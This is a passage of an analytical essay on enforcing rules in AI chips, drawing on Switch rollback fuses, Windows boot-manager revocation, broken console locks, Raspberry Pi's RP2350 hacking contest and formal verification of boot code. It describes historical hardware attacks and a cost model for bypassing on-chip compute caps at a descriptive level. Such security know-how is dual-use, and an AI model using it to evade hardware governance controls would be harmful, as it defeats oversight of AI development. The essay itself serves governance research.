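The Nintendo Switch console shows how quickly a manufacturer can use up fuses. Nintendo Switch Brew's *Fuses*, a page in a hobbyist wiki, lists the number of burnt fuses that corresponds to each system version, from one for version 1.0.0 to nineteen for version 17.0.0. A counter with four fuses would have been full by version 3.0.1. Some neighbouring versions share a number, so owners could move between them. The wiki's entries for *20.0.0* and *22.0.0*, the latter released in March 2026, record further increases, so the count must now be at least 21.

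If the console has fewer burnt fuses than the new version expects, it burns the missing ones during start-up, before the main operating system has loaded. The new version therefore gets no trial period like Espressif's. If the console has more burnt fuses than the version expects, it refuses to start.

The same table gives a separate count for development consoles, which stays at one from version 3.0.0 to version 18.1.0. Unlike customers, developers could therefore return to an older version.

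Fuses can also fail physically. In a forum post titled *RCM switch fuse cannot burn!*, one owner describes a Switch whose fuse count stuck at fifteen and which would no longer start normally after an update to version 13.2.1 or above. That fits the wiki's table, which lists 13.2.1 as the first version to require a count of sixteen. One post can't show how common the fault is, but it suggests that a stuck counter could lock a device out of new firmware.

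A flaw in the code that runs before the check can also let owners bypass it. Owners of early Switch consoles can avoid the fuse check altogether because of a flaw in the boot ROM, according to *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses* (2018, updated 2020).

### Why Microsoft waited

Microsoft had strong evidence that attackers use old signed software. BlackLotus is a bootkit, a malicious program that loads before Windows to control how it starts. It relied on replacing the Windows boot manager, the program that starts Windows, with an older, flawed version (Ogbuanya 2024, *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers*). Microsoft had corrected the flaw in newer versions, but PCs still accepted the old ones.

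In May 2023 Microsoft began blocking vulnerable boot managers, some by version number and others by listing them individually. It then found several ways around the block. In April 2024 it offered a broader remedy that would make PCs stop trusting the 2011 certificate under which all existing Windows boot managers were signed. This would block every old boot manager, including those without the vulnerability, so each PC would first need a new one signed under a 2023 certificate.

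Microsoft released the tools for this but left them switched off. Its *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) sets out a phased schedule. Manual steps came first, in May 2023, followed by a testing phase in April 2024, and Microsoft asked customers to start deploying the change that July. In the last phase, which Microsoft promised to announce at least six months ahead, Windows updates will revoke the old certificate automatically, with no way to opt out. In June 2026, three years after the first release, Microsoft was still revising the instructions and had not set a date for that phase.

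The main reason for caution is that the change could leave machines unable to start. Existing recovery drives and installation discs stop working after the revocation, so an owner whose PC fails may have no working rescue disc. The change also relies on the PC's firmware to store the new lists correctly, and some firmware can't. Microsoft blocked the change on many devices with Qualcomm firmware and on some HP machines until their makers supplied corrections. It also warned that some VMware virtual machines would not start afterwards. Microsoft says it cannot test every combination of hardware and firmware, and asks organisations to try the change on at least one device of each type they use. In guidance for businesses, Microsoft (2025) said it did not plan to deploy the change for them because it wanted to avoid disruption.

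Microsoft's revocation is less permanent than a fuse. Reformatting the disk does not remove it, but an owner can turn off Secure Boot, or on some machines restore the original keys, and start the PC again without the protection. Microsoft hesitated even though owners had this workaround. An AI chip designer could not offer one as freely, because owners who wanted to escape a rule would use it.

Until a PC adopts the change, it may still start an old boot manager that an attacker has put there. The attacker first needs administrative rights or physical access, which makes the risk easier to tolerate. Microsoft has apparently accepted this known weakness for years rather than risk stopping a large number of working machines.

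Google could act faster partly because it designs the Pixel and could test the three affected models. Microsoft has to allow for PCs from many manufacturers, including some that no longer support their machines. An AI chip maker would probably be closer to Google's position, with only a few models to test. But its customers run thousands of identical chips together, so an error that escaped testing could stop a whole data centre at once.

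### Corrections that only go forwards

Reinstalling the old firmware is often the quickest remedy for a bad update, because that version already exists and people know how it behaves. Rollback fuses prevent this, so owners have to wait for the manufacturer to produce a newer release.

That is a reasonable trade-off while the manufacturer can still issue a good newer version. The manufacturer has to be in business, hold the signing key and be willing to do the work, and the device has to run well enough to install the new version. In May 2026, OnePlus paused an update after reports of unexpected restarts and trouble starting up. Android Authority's *OnePlus ends update pause, says you can use your device with confidence* (2026) reports that the company resumed the update within days and said the fault was in an internal build that no customer had received. If such a build had reached customers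 and raised the minimum version, phones that could no longer start could not have downloaded the fix.

This trade-off gets worse as a product ages. Once a manufacturer stops supporting a device, its owner can never run firmware older than the last release that raised the minimum version. For PCs whose firmware can't handle the BlackLotus revocation and whose makers no longer support them, Microsoft recommends upgrading the device.

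Once the owner of an AI chip had installed the repair for an enforcement flaw, rollback protection would stop them returning to the version with the bypass. It would not make them install the repair, and some designers would address that with licences that require a minimum firmware version. Rollback protection would also keep the correction of a wrong rule in place. But if a new release introduces the mistake and raises the minimum version the fuse allows, owners cannot go back to the earlier rule, and have to wait for whoever controls the signing key to agree that the new one is wrong.

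It is hard to say how often these fuses do more good than harm, because data on both are mostly missing. Phones don't normally report that they have refused an old version, and an attacker who knows about the protection may never try. BlackLotus shows that rollback attacks happen, but not how many attacks fuses have prevented. The harm is more visible but badly counted. People who brick a phone are more likely to post about it than people who downgrade without trouble, and forum threads don't show how many people tried. Repair centres' records of replaced motherboards would be a better guide, but OnePlus gave no figure in its statement.

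## Long observation: how locked game consoles held up

Game consoles are the closest long-running test of a rule that a device enforces against its owner. The maker often sells the console for less than it costs to build and earns the money back on games, so the console runs only software the maker has signed. The buyer keeps the machine at home for years and can open it, solder parts to it and try to break the lock as often as they like. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), a conference account by attendees, describes piracy as a possible threat to a console company's existence.

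In Help Net Security's interview *Inside console security*, PlayStation researchers Specter and ChendoChap explain that console makers worry more about users attacking the console than about attacks on users' data. CNAS cites the iPhone's block on unauthorised apps as a precedent for mechanisms in AI chips. Consoles are a harder test than the iPhone because many of their owners want the lock removed.

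The table covers five consoles. The dates of the breaks come mostly from Prado's *Breaking the console*, a history by an engineer who teaches embedded systems.

| Console | Launch | First public break of the permanent layer | Kind of failure | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | November 2005 | 2011, after about 6 years | Physical fault that makes the processor skip a check | Changed later versions of the hardware |
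| PlayStation 3 | November 2006 | December 2010, after 4 years | Key mistake that revealed Sony's signing key | Sued the researcher who published the key, then settled |
| Xbox One | November 2013 | Early 2026, after 12 years | Physical fault during start-up | No update can correct it; later models are not known to be affected |
| Nintendo Switch | March 2017 | April 2018, after 13 months | Code flaw in the boot ROM | Used a revised chip in later units |
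| PlayStation 5 | November 2020 | None confirmed; keys reportedly leaked on 31 December 2025 | Leaked keys | No statement when the leak was reported |

These dates cover only the permanent layer, and attackers can break a console's rule while that layer stays intact. Prado knows of no public break of the PlayStation 4's hardware root of trust since the console launched in 2013. Yet Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* counts the PlayStation 4 as jailbroken by 2016. Attackers got in through its web browser and operating system, where Sony could close the holes with updates.

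### Ways round a sound lock

Sony signed the PlayStation 3's software with ECDSA, a standard signature method that needs a fresh, unpredictable number for every signature, but Sony used the same number each time. In December 2010 a research group called fail0verflow showed that anyone with two of these signatures could work out Sony's secret signing key. George Hotz, another researcher, then published the key, which let anyone sign software that a PlayStation 3 would accept as Sony's own.

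The consoles checked signatures correctly, but Sony had made a mistake when creating them. Prado explains that the company could not easily revoke the key because it was part of the console's root of trust. Even a perfect boot ROM can therefore fail if attackers obtain the signing key. Spare keys like those in OpenTitan and Caliptra might have helped Sony, provided it corrected its signing process before using them. An agency that signed rules for AI chips would face the same danger for as long as the chips were in use.

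Pirates got into the Xbox 360 through its DVD drive, which Microsoft had bought from another company. GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus* describes the console's security architecture as very tight, except for the drive's unencrypted firmware. Another attack exploited a debugging connection and weak rollback protection, and Microsoft blocked it with a software update. But only new hardware could prevent an attack in 2011, which used cheap equipment to briefly disturb the processor so that it skipped a check during start-up.

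In October 2026, when the Xbox 360 was almost 21 years old, a developer known as Grimdoomer released an attack on it called Peer Pressure. *How the Peer Pressure softmod broke the Xbox 360 after 20 years* (Rob, 2026) describes it as a lasting modification made through software alone. The attack gets past the hypervisor, the program that supervises the console's operating system, by exploiting delays in the hard disk.

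Researchers who propose new ways to detect tampering often cite "modchips", the small chips that console owners solder in to defeat copy protection. In *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor (2024) argue that errors in design and implementation were the root causes of such cases, and that the research rarely discusses these errors. Most of the failures above support their complaint.

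### The Nintendo Switch

Nintendo chose an existing Nvidia chip, the Tegra X1, for the Switch. According to SiliconANGLE's *‘Unpatchable’ Nvidia Tegra X-1 flaw affects Nintendo Switch and other devices* (2018), the same chip was in Google's Pixel C tablet and Nvidia's Shield media box. In April 2018 Kate Temkin, a member of the group ReSwitched, disclosed a flaw in the chip's boot ROM and named it Fusée Gelée.

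The flaw, which Temkin attributed to a "coding mistake", is a buffer overflow in the code that receives data in the chip's recovery mode. The code copies more data than fits in the memory set aside for it, and the excess overwrites information that determines what the processor does next. An owner with the console in hand can therefore run any software before the signature check, which also defeats the console's fuse counter. The Register's *I got 99 secure devices but a Nintendo Switch ain't one* adds that the attack exposes secrets stored in the chip's fuses.

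Nvidia had planned for mistakes to some extent. Temkin explained that the factory can make minor patches, known as "ipatches", to this boot ROM, but that nobody can patch it after the device leaves. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* reports that 14.8 million consoles had already shipped. Nintendo later moved to a revised chip, the Tegra X1+, which does not have the flaw.

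In hindsight, the flaw was also avoidable. The Register reports that it affects Tegra chips older than the X2, which came out in 2016. The Switch went on sale in March 2017, so Nvidia seems to have had an unaffected chip on the market before Nintendo sold the first Switch. It is unclear whether Nvidia had noticed the mistake by then or had removed it by chance when rewriting the code, and the company declined to comment.

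Temkin had told Nvidia about the flaw privately and agreed to withhold the details until 15 June, unless another group published first. One did within days of her announcement, so she released everything. Fail0verflow had its own working exploit for the same ROM, and a group called Team Xecuter was developing software around this flaw or a very similar one. Since at least three groups had apparently found much the same flaw at about the same time, it would probably have become public soon even if Temkin had kept quiet.

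Nintendo couldn't stop owners from using the flaw, but it could still punish them. Engadget noted that the company might detect altered consoles and ban them from online play. Sony cuts off PlayStation Network access for owners who jailbreak a PlayStation 4. Such bans can hit innocent players, as one wave of Xbox bans did, according to GamesIndustry.biz. They also work only if the owner wants something the maker still controls. A company that trains AI models in its own data centre may need nothing more from the chip maker, unless the chip depends on renewed licences.

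### The PlayStation 5's leaked keys

On 31 December 2025, reports appeared that someone had published keys stored permanently in the PlayStation 5's main chip. Harper wrote in *Sony Faces Unpatchable PS5 Jailbreak Threat After ROM Keys Leak* that the console had "essentially been cracked". Tom's Hardware's *PlayStation 5 ROM keys leaked* was more careful. It called the keys "allegedly" leaked and stressed that the leak did not by itself jailbreak the console.

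The more careful reading is better supported. Both articles describe the keys as letting someone decrypt the console's bootloader, which they could then read to look for mistakes. To replace it with their own program, they would still need either Sony's signing key, which nobody is reported to have, or a flaw in the code that checks the signature. The PlayStation 3 leak was much worse because it gave away the signing key.

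Reading the code still helps an attacker. Specter and ChendoChap explain that the PlayStation 5 can run its operating system's code but crashes if anyone tries to read it, which is a serious obstacle for researchers. The leaked keys would remove a similar obstacle for the bootloader. Sony cannot change the keys in consoles it has already sold. It could put new keys in future chips, or recall every console and replace its motherboard, though Tom's Hardware considers a recall unlikely because of the cost.

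Much about the leak remains unconfirmed. Both articles rely on the same blog, The Cybersec Guru, for their main claims, so they don't corroborate each other. Sony had not commented when the articles appeared. Harper did not know whether the PlayStation 5 Pro uses the same keys.

Later events fit the cautious view. In October 2026, almost ten months after the leak, *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (Campbell, 2026) reported on a video that appeared to show a hack of the console's newest firmware. The attack went through the kernel, which Sony can update. If the leaked keys had been enough to defeat the permanent layer, hackers would have had less reason to work on a hole that Sony could close.

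### How Microsoft designed the Xbox One

Microsoft explained its approach in public talks in 2019. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), the summary of one of them, begins by noting that people had modified every earlier console to play pirated games. Tony Chen, who had worked on the Xbox One's security, said that it and the PlayStation 4 had both gone nearly six years without this happening. His claim was too favorable to the PlayStation 4, since Kotaku dates jailbreaks of that console to 2016.

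According to 3mdeb, Microsoft treated the console's owner as the attacker and decided to trust only the main processor, because its circuits are too small for an owner to alter at a reasonable price. An owner could replace any other part, including the disk and the memory, with a device that imitates it, so the console treats everything it reads from those parts as possibly false.

A laboratory with the equipment that chip makers use can defeat even the processor's security. Microsoft accepted this and aimed instead to make an attack cost the owner more than the price of ten games, about $600, so that buying the games would be cheaper.

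Microsoft also kept the permanent part small. RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026) describes the operating system, hypervisor and firmware as separately signed and protected by keys that change over time, so an attacker who breaks one version cannot automatically decrypt the next. Microsoft could replace all of these layers except the boot ROM of the security processor, which holds only about 19 kilobytes of executable code, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. Microsoft reviewed this code heavily and added random delays, two kinds of signature and checks for corrupted instructions. It later reused the design in Pluton, a security processor for Windows PCs, and credited it with resisting physical attacks while allowing recovery from software bugs.

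### What happened in 2026

Markus Gaasedelen, a security researcher, has broken the Xbox One's permanent layer with an attack called Bliss, which he presented at the RE//verse conference in early 2026. On 23 March, Schneier (2026) called it "an impressive feat" in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked*. Bliss briefly lowers the processor's voltage so that the processor skips or misreads instructions in the boot ROM. The attacker can then run unsigned software at every level and decrypt the console's games and firmware, and no update can prevent this.

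Unlike the Switch's flaw, this one does not depend on a programming mistake, because the processor would fail to follow even correct instructions.

The attack takes a lot of work. Semiconductor Engineering reports that Gaasedelen had to build his own equipment and restart consoles from a hundred thousand to millions of times while he tuned it. To repeat the attack, an owner has to solder parts to the motherboard. It also works only on the original model, and Kotaku describes the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X as unaffected so far. *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a set of Microsoft slides, lists protection against this kind of physical fault as a feature of the Xbox One X. Microsoft had therefore strengthened the design years before anyone publicly showed that the original needed it.

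TechSpot calls Bliss the first public and reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences, but there may have been an earlier private one. 3mdeb recalls that in 2019 Chen described a group that had bought several consoles and defeated the protections by taking the chip apart layer by layer. The account is short and second-hand, and the group's work seems to have produced nothing that ordinary owners could use. Still, the account suggests that a well-equipped laboratory got in more than six years before the public break.

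The design served Microsoft's purpose very well. On its company page about Tony Chen, Microsoft claims that nobody has hacked the console "to enable piracy and cheating", and that was at least roughly true for the twelve years in which Microsoft was selling games for it. Researchers found flaws in the operating system, including one made public in 2024, but Microsoft could correct those. The Xbox One is the best evidence available that a manufacturer can protect a small permanent core from the console's owners for a decade if everything else remains replaceable.

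The Xbox One's twelve years are weaker evidence than they seem, because fewer people may have been trying to break into it. The PlayStation 4 outsold it by two to one. From 2016, Microsoft also let owners install their own apps and emulators (programs that run games made for older machines) through an official Developer Mode. Modern Vintage Gamer, a commentator on console security, argues that this removed most people's reason to attack the console, according to Kotaku. We can't tell how much of the twelve years was due to the small core and how much to the weaker motive. The iPhone's boot ROMs were also small, yet they had the checkm8 and usbliter8 flaws.

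Microsoft's first Xbox used a single lock to keep out copied games, unlicensed commercial software and the free operating system Linux. XboxDevWiki's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* argues that this made the system simpler but gave three groups a reason to break it. People who only wanted to run Linux had to defeat the same lock as pirates, so pirates could use any method that Linux users published.

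An AI chip with too broad a rule could have the same problem. If a cap on training also stops a weather service from building a harmless model, the service's engineers have a reason to look for a bypass, and so do academics and anyone else whose harmless work is blocked. A mistake in the rule can therefore lead people to find a flaw in its enforcement. An official exemption for harmless work would give fewer people a reason to look, much as Developer Mode seems to have done.

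### When an attack pays

An inequality can express Microsoft's target of ten games. Suppose a bypass is worth *G* per device to the owner, and costs *F* to develop plus *c* per device to apply. An owner with *n* devices profits from it if *nG* > *F* + *nc*.

A console owner has one device and gains perhaps $600, so they would never pay to develop an attack. Hobbyists and researchers usually develop it instead, for enjoyment or reputation. According to the summary of Gaasedelen's talk, "unhackable" came to sound "more like a challenge". Once they publish the method, *F* falls to almost nothing for everyone else, and only *c* still protects the maker. On the Switch *c* was tiny, while on the Xbox One it is still high. TechSpot mentions speculation that developers will turn Bliss into a modchip that automates the work, which would lower *c*.

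The numbers are very different for AI chips. In an invented case, a bypass is worth $5,000 per chip and costs $20 million to develop, plus $1,000 per chip to apply. A company with 1,000 chips would gain $5 million and spend $21 million, so it would leave the lock alone. A company with 10,000 chips would gain $50 million and spend $30 million. The break-even point is 5,000 chips, and large AI data centres have far more. Bypassing a design that withstood hobbyists for twelve years could be well within a single customer's budget.

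Some proposals address this problem by making each chip take more work to unlock. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that even an attacker with a published method would have to make thousands of precise physical alterations to every one. Its most demanding case is a state that holds the chips and openly tries to unlock them, which no console maker had to plan for.

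A government that believes its security is at stake might pay for an attack that no company could justify financially. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* warns that covert evasion could bring military as well as economic advantages, so governments may be strongly motivated to tamper.

Microsoft could tolerate a few people modifying their consoles' hardware, because a console maker loses money only if many customers stop buying games. A limit on dangerous AI training could fail completely if even one owner with enough chips got around it. By that standard, the Xbox One's lock would count as broken once the first capable laboratory got in, which had happened by 2019 according to 3mdeb's account.

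AI chips also cost much more than consoles and have far fewer owners. Hobbyists can't easily buy one to experiment on, so fewer people will look for flaws, and those who do are more likely to keep what they find secret. Console flaws generally became public because the people who found them wanted credit or wanted other owners to benefit. Console makers could then correct their next chip, but the maker of an AI chip might not get that warning.

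AI chips are easier to police than game consoles mainly because they are easier to inspect. Large numbers of them sit together in data centres that inspectors could visit, whereas Nintendo cannot send inspectors into 14.8 million homes. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) distinguishes hardware that shows evidence of tampering afterwards from hardware that reacts at once by erasing its secrets or destroying itself. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the right standard is reliable evidence of tampering, as in the international inspection of nuclear sites, because no chip can be made completely tamper-proof.

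Inspectors would have a good chance of noticing an attack like Bliss, which requires soldering. They might miss one like the Switch attack, which exploits a code flaw and can leave the hardware looking untouched. A state could also refuse to let them in. If inspectors found evidence of tampering, other governments would have grounds to respond.

The survival times in the table come almost entirely from human attackers. The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (December 2026) reported that AI models from the two companies had independently found a critical flaw in PC start-up firmware that people had missed for 18 years. The flaw lets attackers bypass Secure Boot. AI may shorten the search less for a physical attack such as Bliss, which still requires a workbench and many restarts.

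## Tests before release: attack contests and formal proofs

In response to this record, chip makers can make a strong case that thorough checks before sale can leave few errors in permanent code, which nobody can repair afterward. They can pay outsiders to attack the chip, prove mathematically that its code is free of certain mistakes, or publish the design for anyone to inspect.

### Raspberry Pi's contest

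In August 2024, Raspberry Pi, a British maker of small, cheap computers, launched the RP2350, a microcontroller. Microcontrollers are simple chips that run devices such as displays or synthesisers. The RP2350 costs about a dollar, but it has secure boot and circuits meant to detect "glitches", voltage faults like the one that broke the Xbox One. Before the launch, two specialists in hardware attacks, Thomas Roth and Colin O'Flynn, tested its security features for the company. Raspberry Pi then invited everyone else to try to hack the chip, conceding in *Can you hack our new chip* that "everything is hackable given enough time and resources".

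Raspberry Pi stored a secret value in the chip's one-time programmable memory and offered $10,000 to the first person who could extract it within a month. Nobody did, and in September 2024 the company doubled the prize and extended the deadline to the end of the year. *Security through transparency*, Raspberry Pi's January 2025 announcement of the results, reports four valid entries. The security firm Hextree, which Raspberry Pi had separately hired to examine the chip, found a fifth weakness.

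| Finder | Kind of attack | What it achieved | In the revised chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aedan Cullen | Power fault while the chip reads its security settings | Turned debugging back on, which exposes the secret | Corrected in the circuits |
| Marius Muench | Voltage fault in the boot ROM | Ran unsigned code | Corrected in the boot ROM |
| Kévin Courdesses | Laser fault during the signature check | Ran unsigned code | Corrected in the boot ROM |
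| IOActive | Laboratory imaging of the memory cells | Read neighbouring bits in combined pairs, which is most of the way to the secret | Not corrected |
| Hextree | Electromagnetic faults in the boot ROM | Opened memory that should have been locked | Corrected in the boot ROM |

Apple's boot ROM flaws took up to eight and a half years to become public, while the RP2350's took just over five months. The comparison is rough because the RP2350 was a new target with a prize attached, but it suggests that money and an open invitation can help people find flaws years sooner. Raspberry Pi paid each of the four entrants the full $20,000. It also learned that it had overestimated the effectiveness of its glitch detectors and the cost of a laser attack.

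If the contest had ended after its original month, the chip would have looked secure. Muench described his entry as several months of work with many dead ends. Thirty days of testing without a reported break therefore gives a designer very little evidence that an AI chip is secure.

All five attacks need physical access and special equipment. Unlike checkm8 and the Nintendo Switch attack, none works just by sending the chip bad data. This reflects well on Raspberry Pi's programmers, although entrants needed only one way in and had no reason to keep looking for others. Muench, Cullen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Security through Transparency* that the attacks succeeded despite hardware features designed specifically to stop them.

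### The chips already sold

The corrected chip arrived almost a year after the original. According to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 A4, RP2354, and a new Hacking Challenge*, engineers could make the corrections by changing only some of the wiring layers, including the part that holds the boot ROM. The company stopped making the old version and withdrew its remaining stock of loose chips from distributors.

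By then Raspberry Pi had sold more than half a million Pico 2 and Pico 2 W boards, which use the RP2350, and other companies had put the chip into their own products. The contest did not protect the units already in use. That figure probably overstates the harm, because many buyers are hobbyists who never switch on secure boot. Boards with older chips also stayed in shops for a while. One customer commented that an approved reseller would offer the new version only after selling out of the old one.

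Some owners could protect themselves by burning further settings into the chip. One setting disables the USB bootloader, which blocks Hextree's attack but also prevents firmware updates over USB. Raspberry Pi had no fix for Cullen's or Courdesses's attack on the original chip.

This contest tested the first version of the RP2350 after release and the second version before release. An AI chip maker could run a similar contest on sample chips before mass production, and some proposals for AI chips include bounties. The maker would have to delay the launch by months, and by more months if somebody won.

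When a reader asked whether Raspberry Pi's openness publicised exploits, Eben Upton, the company's chief executive, agreed that it did and added that the best strategy may change as the number of vulnerable devices grows. The maker of an AI chip has to redesign it if an attack is published before launch, but once ten thousand chips are in a data centre, their owner can learn from a published attack how to escape the rule.

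Raspberry Pi opened another contest in July 2025, for attacks that recover a secret encryption key by measuring the chip's power use. Nobody had won after almost six months, so the company switched off one of the defences to make the task easier and extended the deadline to the end of October 2026, according to Raspberry Pi's *RP2350 Hacking Challenge 2*. The software may be good enough to resist these attacks, or, as a reader suggested beneath the announcement, the $20,000 prize may be too small to attract the people who could succeed. A bypass for a large fleet of AI chips could be worth millions to whoever held it, so a contest would have to offer far more before the lack of a winner was good evidence that the chips were secure.

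### What Amazon proved about its boot code

Even if many people attack a chip and fail, someone may still succeed later. Formal verification aims for a stronger result, a machine-checked proof that code meets a stated specification for every possible input. Ordinary tests can't cover every input, because even a program that reads just two 32-bit numbers has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of them.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, used a method called model checking on the code that starts its servers. An AWS engineer on the project explains the method in the interview *Daniel Schwartz-Narbonne shares how automated reasoning is helping achieve the provable security*. The model checker turns each line of the program into an equation for how that line changes the computer's state. It then uses a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of equations, to check whether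 any input leads to a bug.

Suppose a program copies *n* bytes into a space that holds 1,024. The space overflows if the program reaches the copying step with *n* > 1,024. If the programmer added a check that stops the program unless *n* ≤ 1,024, the solver has to find a number that is both above 1,024 and not above it. No such number exists, which proves that this overflow can't happen. If the programmer forgot the check, the solver produces an example such as *n* = 1,025.

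Cook, Khazem and colleagues (2020), in *Model checking boot code from AWS data centers*, applied this to 783 lines of boot code. The code prepares the machine, loads a second program from one of three sources and starts it. They proved that the code is memory safe, meaning that it never writes past the end of a buffer or uses a pointer to memory that isn't there. The result holds for every configuration of the machine, each of the three sources and every possible second program. The proof took about ten minutes on one processor core, and AWS reruns it whenever a developer changes the code.

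The proof depends on several assumptions, which Cook and colleagues set out:

- The spaces for the second program and for temporary data are each 1,024 bytes.
- The functions for cryptography, error-detecting checksums and printing messages may return any value but do nothing else.
- The functions that copy and fill memory behave as the tool's own simplified versions do.
- The proof ignores a loop that flashes the console lights when start-up fails.

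Most of these simplifications are reasonable. Cook and colleagues acknowledge they could have missed memory errors inside the simplified functions, and suggest checking those functions separately.

A proof like this would probably have caught the Switch flaw, a buffer overflow, if Nvidia had applied one to the code for the chip's recovery mode. The mistake behind checkm8 is also a memory error. Formal verification is a much better way to find such errors than waiting for somebody to report them, and it can easily handle a few hundred lines of permanent code.

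But the AWS proof of memory safety lets the cryptographic functions return any value, so it doesn't show whether the code rejects a forged signature. A program that started every piece of software it received, signed or unsigned, could still be memory safe. Engineers would have to state and prove the rule about signatures separately.

The hardware model also limits a proof, which can cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to include in the model. Cook and colleagues were cautious and let the devices connected to the processor return any value, even a wrong one. But their description does not cover a device that writes data to the wrong place in memory on its own, which is roughly what the USB controller in Apple's A12 did.

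Engineers can narrow this gap by also verifying the hardware design. lowRISC, the non-profit that maintains OpenTitan, has a proof for Ibex, the small processor inside it. *Open Source Correctness Proof for Ibex* states that, given equivalent inputs, the circuit design and the official instruction specification will always produce the same memory operations in the same order. The proof has caveats, for example about how the processor fetches instructions, but anyone can rerun it with free tools in under 45 minutes.

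Larger programs are harder to verify. *A Case Study in Firmware Verification* (2026) tried six analysis tools on the TDX Module, Intel firmware that isolates customers' virtual machines from the cloud operator, and identified obstacles specific to firmware, including deciding what to assume about the hardware. Intel's *From Benchmarks to Proofs* describes starting with a model that allows more behaviour than the real hardware does, then tightening it only when it causes a false alarm. This is slower than assuming that the hardware works, but it is less likely to hide a real flaw. The extra work is another reason for designers to keep permanent code small.

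### How Caliptra and OpenTitan check their ROMs

Because Caliptra and OpenTitan are open-source, outsiders can look for mistakes before a manufacturer commits the ROM to silicon.

In August and September 2023, two consultants from the security company NCC Group spent 30 working days examining Caliptra's code. *Caliptra Security Assessment* (Kisliakov, Puncer Kugler and colleagues, 2023) lists 26 findings, half of them only for information. Seven were in the ROM, including a high-risk flaw that could have let a malicious chip around Caliptra make it verify a clean piece of firmware and then load a different one. The Caliptra team fixed all seven by mid-October, which would have been impossible if the ROM had already been in customers' hardware.

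The auditors praised the project for using Rust, a programming language that prevents most memory errors. Programmers can mark passages of Rust code as "unsafe" where they need to switch off some of its protection, and Caliptra had hundreds of these passages. The auditors didn't have time to read them all, so they focused on those an attacker could most easily reach.

Kisliakov and colleagues were less confident about the defences against physical faults. Caliptra relied on extra checks and random delays in its software, and they compared adding such measures throughout a large program to "playing whack-a-mole". While retesting the corrections, they found that one of the protective checks was weak. They recommended sensors and other defences in the hardware, though the RP2350 had glitch detectors and attackers still broke its security with this kind of attack.

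Microsoft also supports its case for Caliptra with published tests, formal verification by outside firms and scrutiny from academic researchers. But in August 2026 the project disclosed another serious flaw in its ROM. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-11835 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker who already controls the firmware of another controller in the same chip can change a firmware update after it is verified but before it is used, and so bypass secure boot. OSV's *CVE-2026-11835* (2026), from a database of flaws in open-source software, adds that the chip's attestation, its signed report of what it is running, would still describe the original firmware. An inspector who relied on that report to check an AI chip would therefore not detect the change.

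This is the same general kind of mistake as the high-risk one from 2023, a gap between checking and use, but it affects ROM versions 2.1.0 and 2.1.1, and the auditors had examined a much earlier version. Any new feature in permanent code can reintroduce a kind of mistake that reviewers have already removed, so an audit is good evidence only for the version the auditors read.

OSV's *CVE-2026-11836* (2026) describes a less serious flaw that also affects ROM versions 2.0.0 to 2.0.2. It allows permission to debug one device to be used on others that share the same unlocking authority. It is unclear whether any chips on sale contain the affected versions. If none do, open review caught both flaws in time, but the flaws are permanent in any chips that do.

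OpenTitan keeps its ROM simple and relies heavily on automated testing. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) reports more than 40,000 tests every night, with coverage above 90%. Coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercise, so a covered line may still fail with an input that wasn't tested.

Fraunhofer AISEC, a specialist laboratory, has also tested OpenTitan's chips. Its *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes attacks with lasers, electromagnetic pulses and power measurements on engineering samples and production chips. The public summary presents these tests as evidence of robust security but lists no individual weaknesses, so outsiders can't judge how serious any weaknesses were. Under a later agreement, described in Fraunhofer AISEC's *Independent evaluation of the world's first open-source silicon Root of Trust (RoT)*,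 the laboratory will examine designs before and after they go to the factory. Testing engineering samples is probably the best chance to find physical weaknesses while the maker can still correct them, since many of these attacks need a real chip.

### What a perfect proof would leave out

Flawless boot code would not have protected the RP2350. A proof about a program normally assumes that the processor carries out every instruction, and several of the contest's attacks worked by making instructions fail. Engineers could model a processor in which any one instruction may fail, and prove that the code stays secure anyway. That would be worth doing, but the proof would not cover an attacker who causes more faults than the model allows. Hextree's attack on the memory lock, for example, used two.

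A proof about the chip also can't protect the signing key, which Sony gave away through a mistake made outside the console.

A wrong rule is even harder to catch, because the proof can be complete and the hardware can work as designed. For example, the imagined chip caps training at *C* operations. It adds up the operations it has allowed so far and permits another job only if that job would not push the total above *C*. The specification is that the total never exceeds *C*, whatever jobs the owner submits.

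Suppose a programmer stores the total in 64 bits. The counter would return to zero after about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so it could never reach a cap of 10²⁶. A verification tool that models the actual bits would find this mistake. The engineers would widen the counter to at least 87 bits and rerun the proof, which would then succeed.

Suppose the experts chose the wrong cap. They set *C* at 10²⁶ operations, but a dangerous model needs only 2 × 10²⁵, while a harmless protein-folding model needs 1.5 × 10²⁶. The chip allows the dangerous model and blocks the harmless one, as its specification requires. The proof is still valid, as it would be with a cap a thousand times higher or lower, provided the counter was wide enough. It therefore offers no evidence that 10²⁶ was a sensible choice.

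AI systems may make proofs like this much less work to write. Engineers would not need to trust the AI, because a separate program checks each step and rejects invalid proofs. They would still need to read the specification closely, since an AI could produce a valid proof of something weaker than they intended. Using AI to write the proof also would not make it any better evidence that the cap was right.

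Engineers can prove the counting code correct for every cap within a chosen range because the proof doesn't depend on the cap's exact value. AWS did something similar when it proved its boot code safe for every configuration. If the ROM held only the counting code and signed firmware supplied the cap, the experts could correct a wrong cap without repeating the proof. The engineers could also prove that the chip accepts a new cap only with a valid signature, but whoever held the key could still sign a bad cap.

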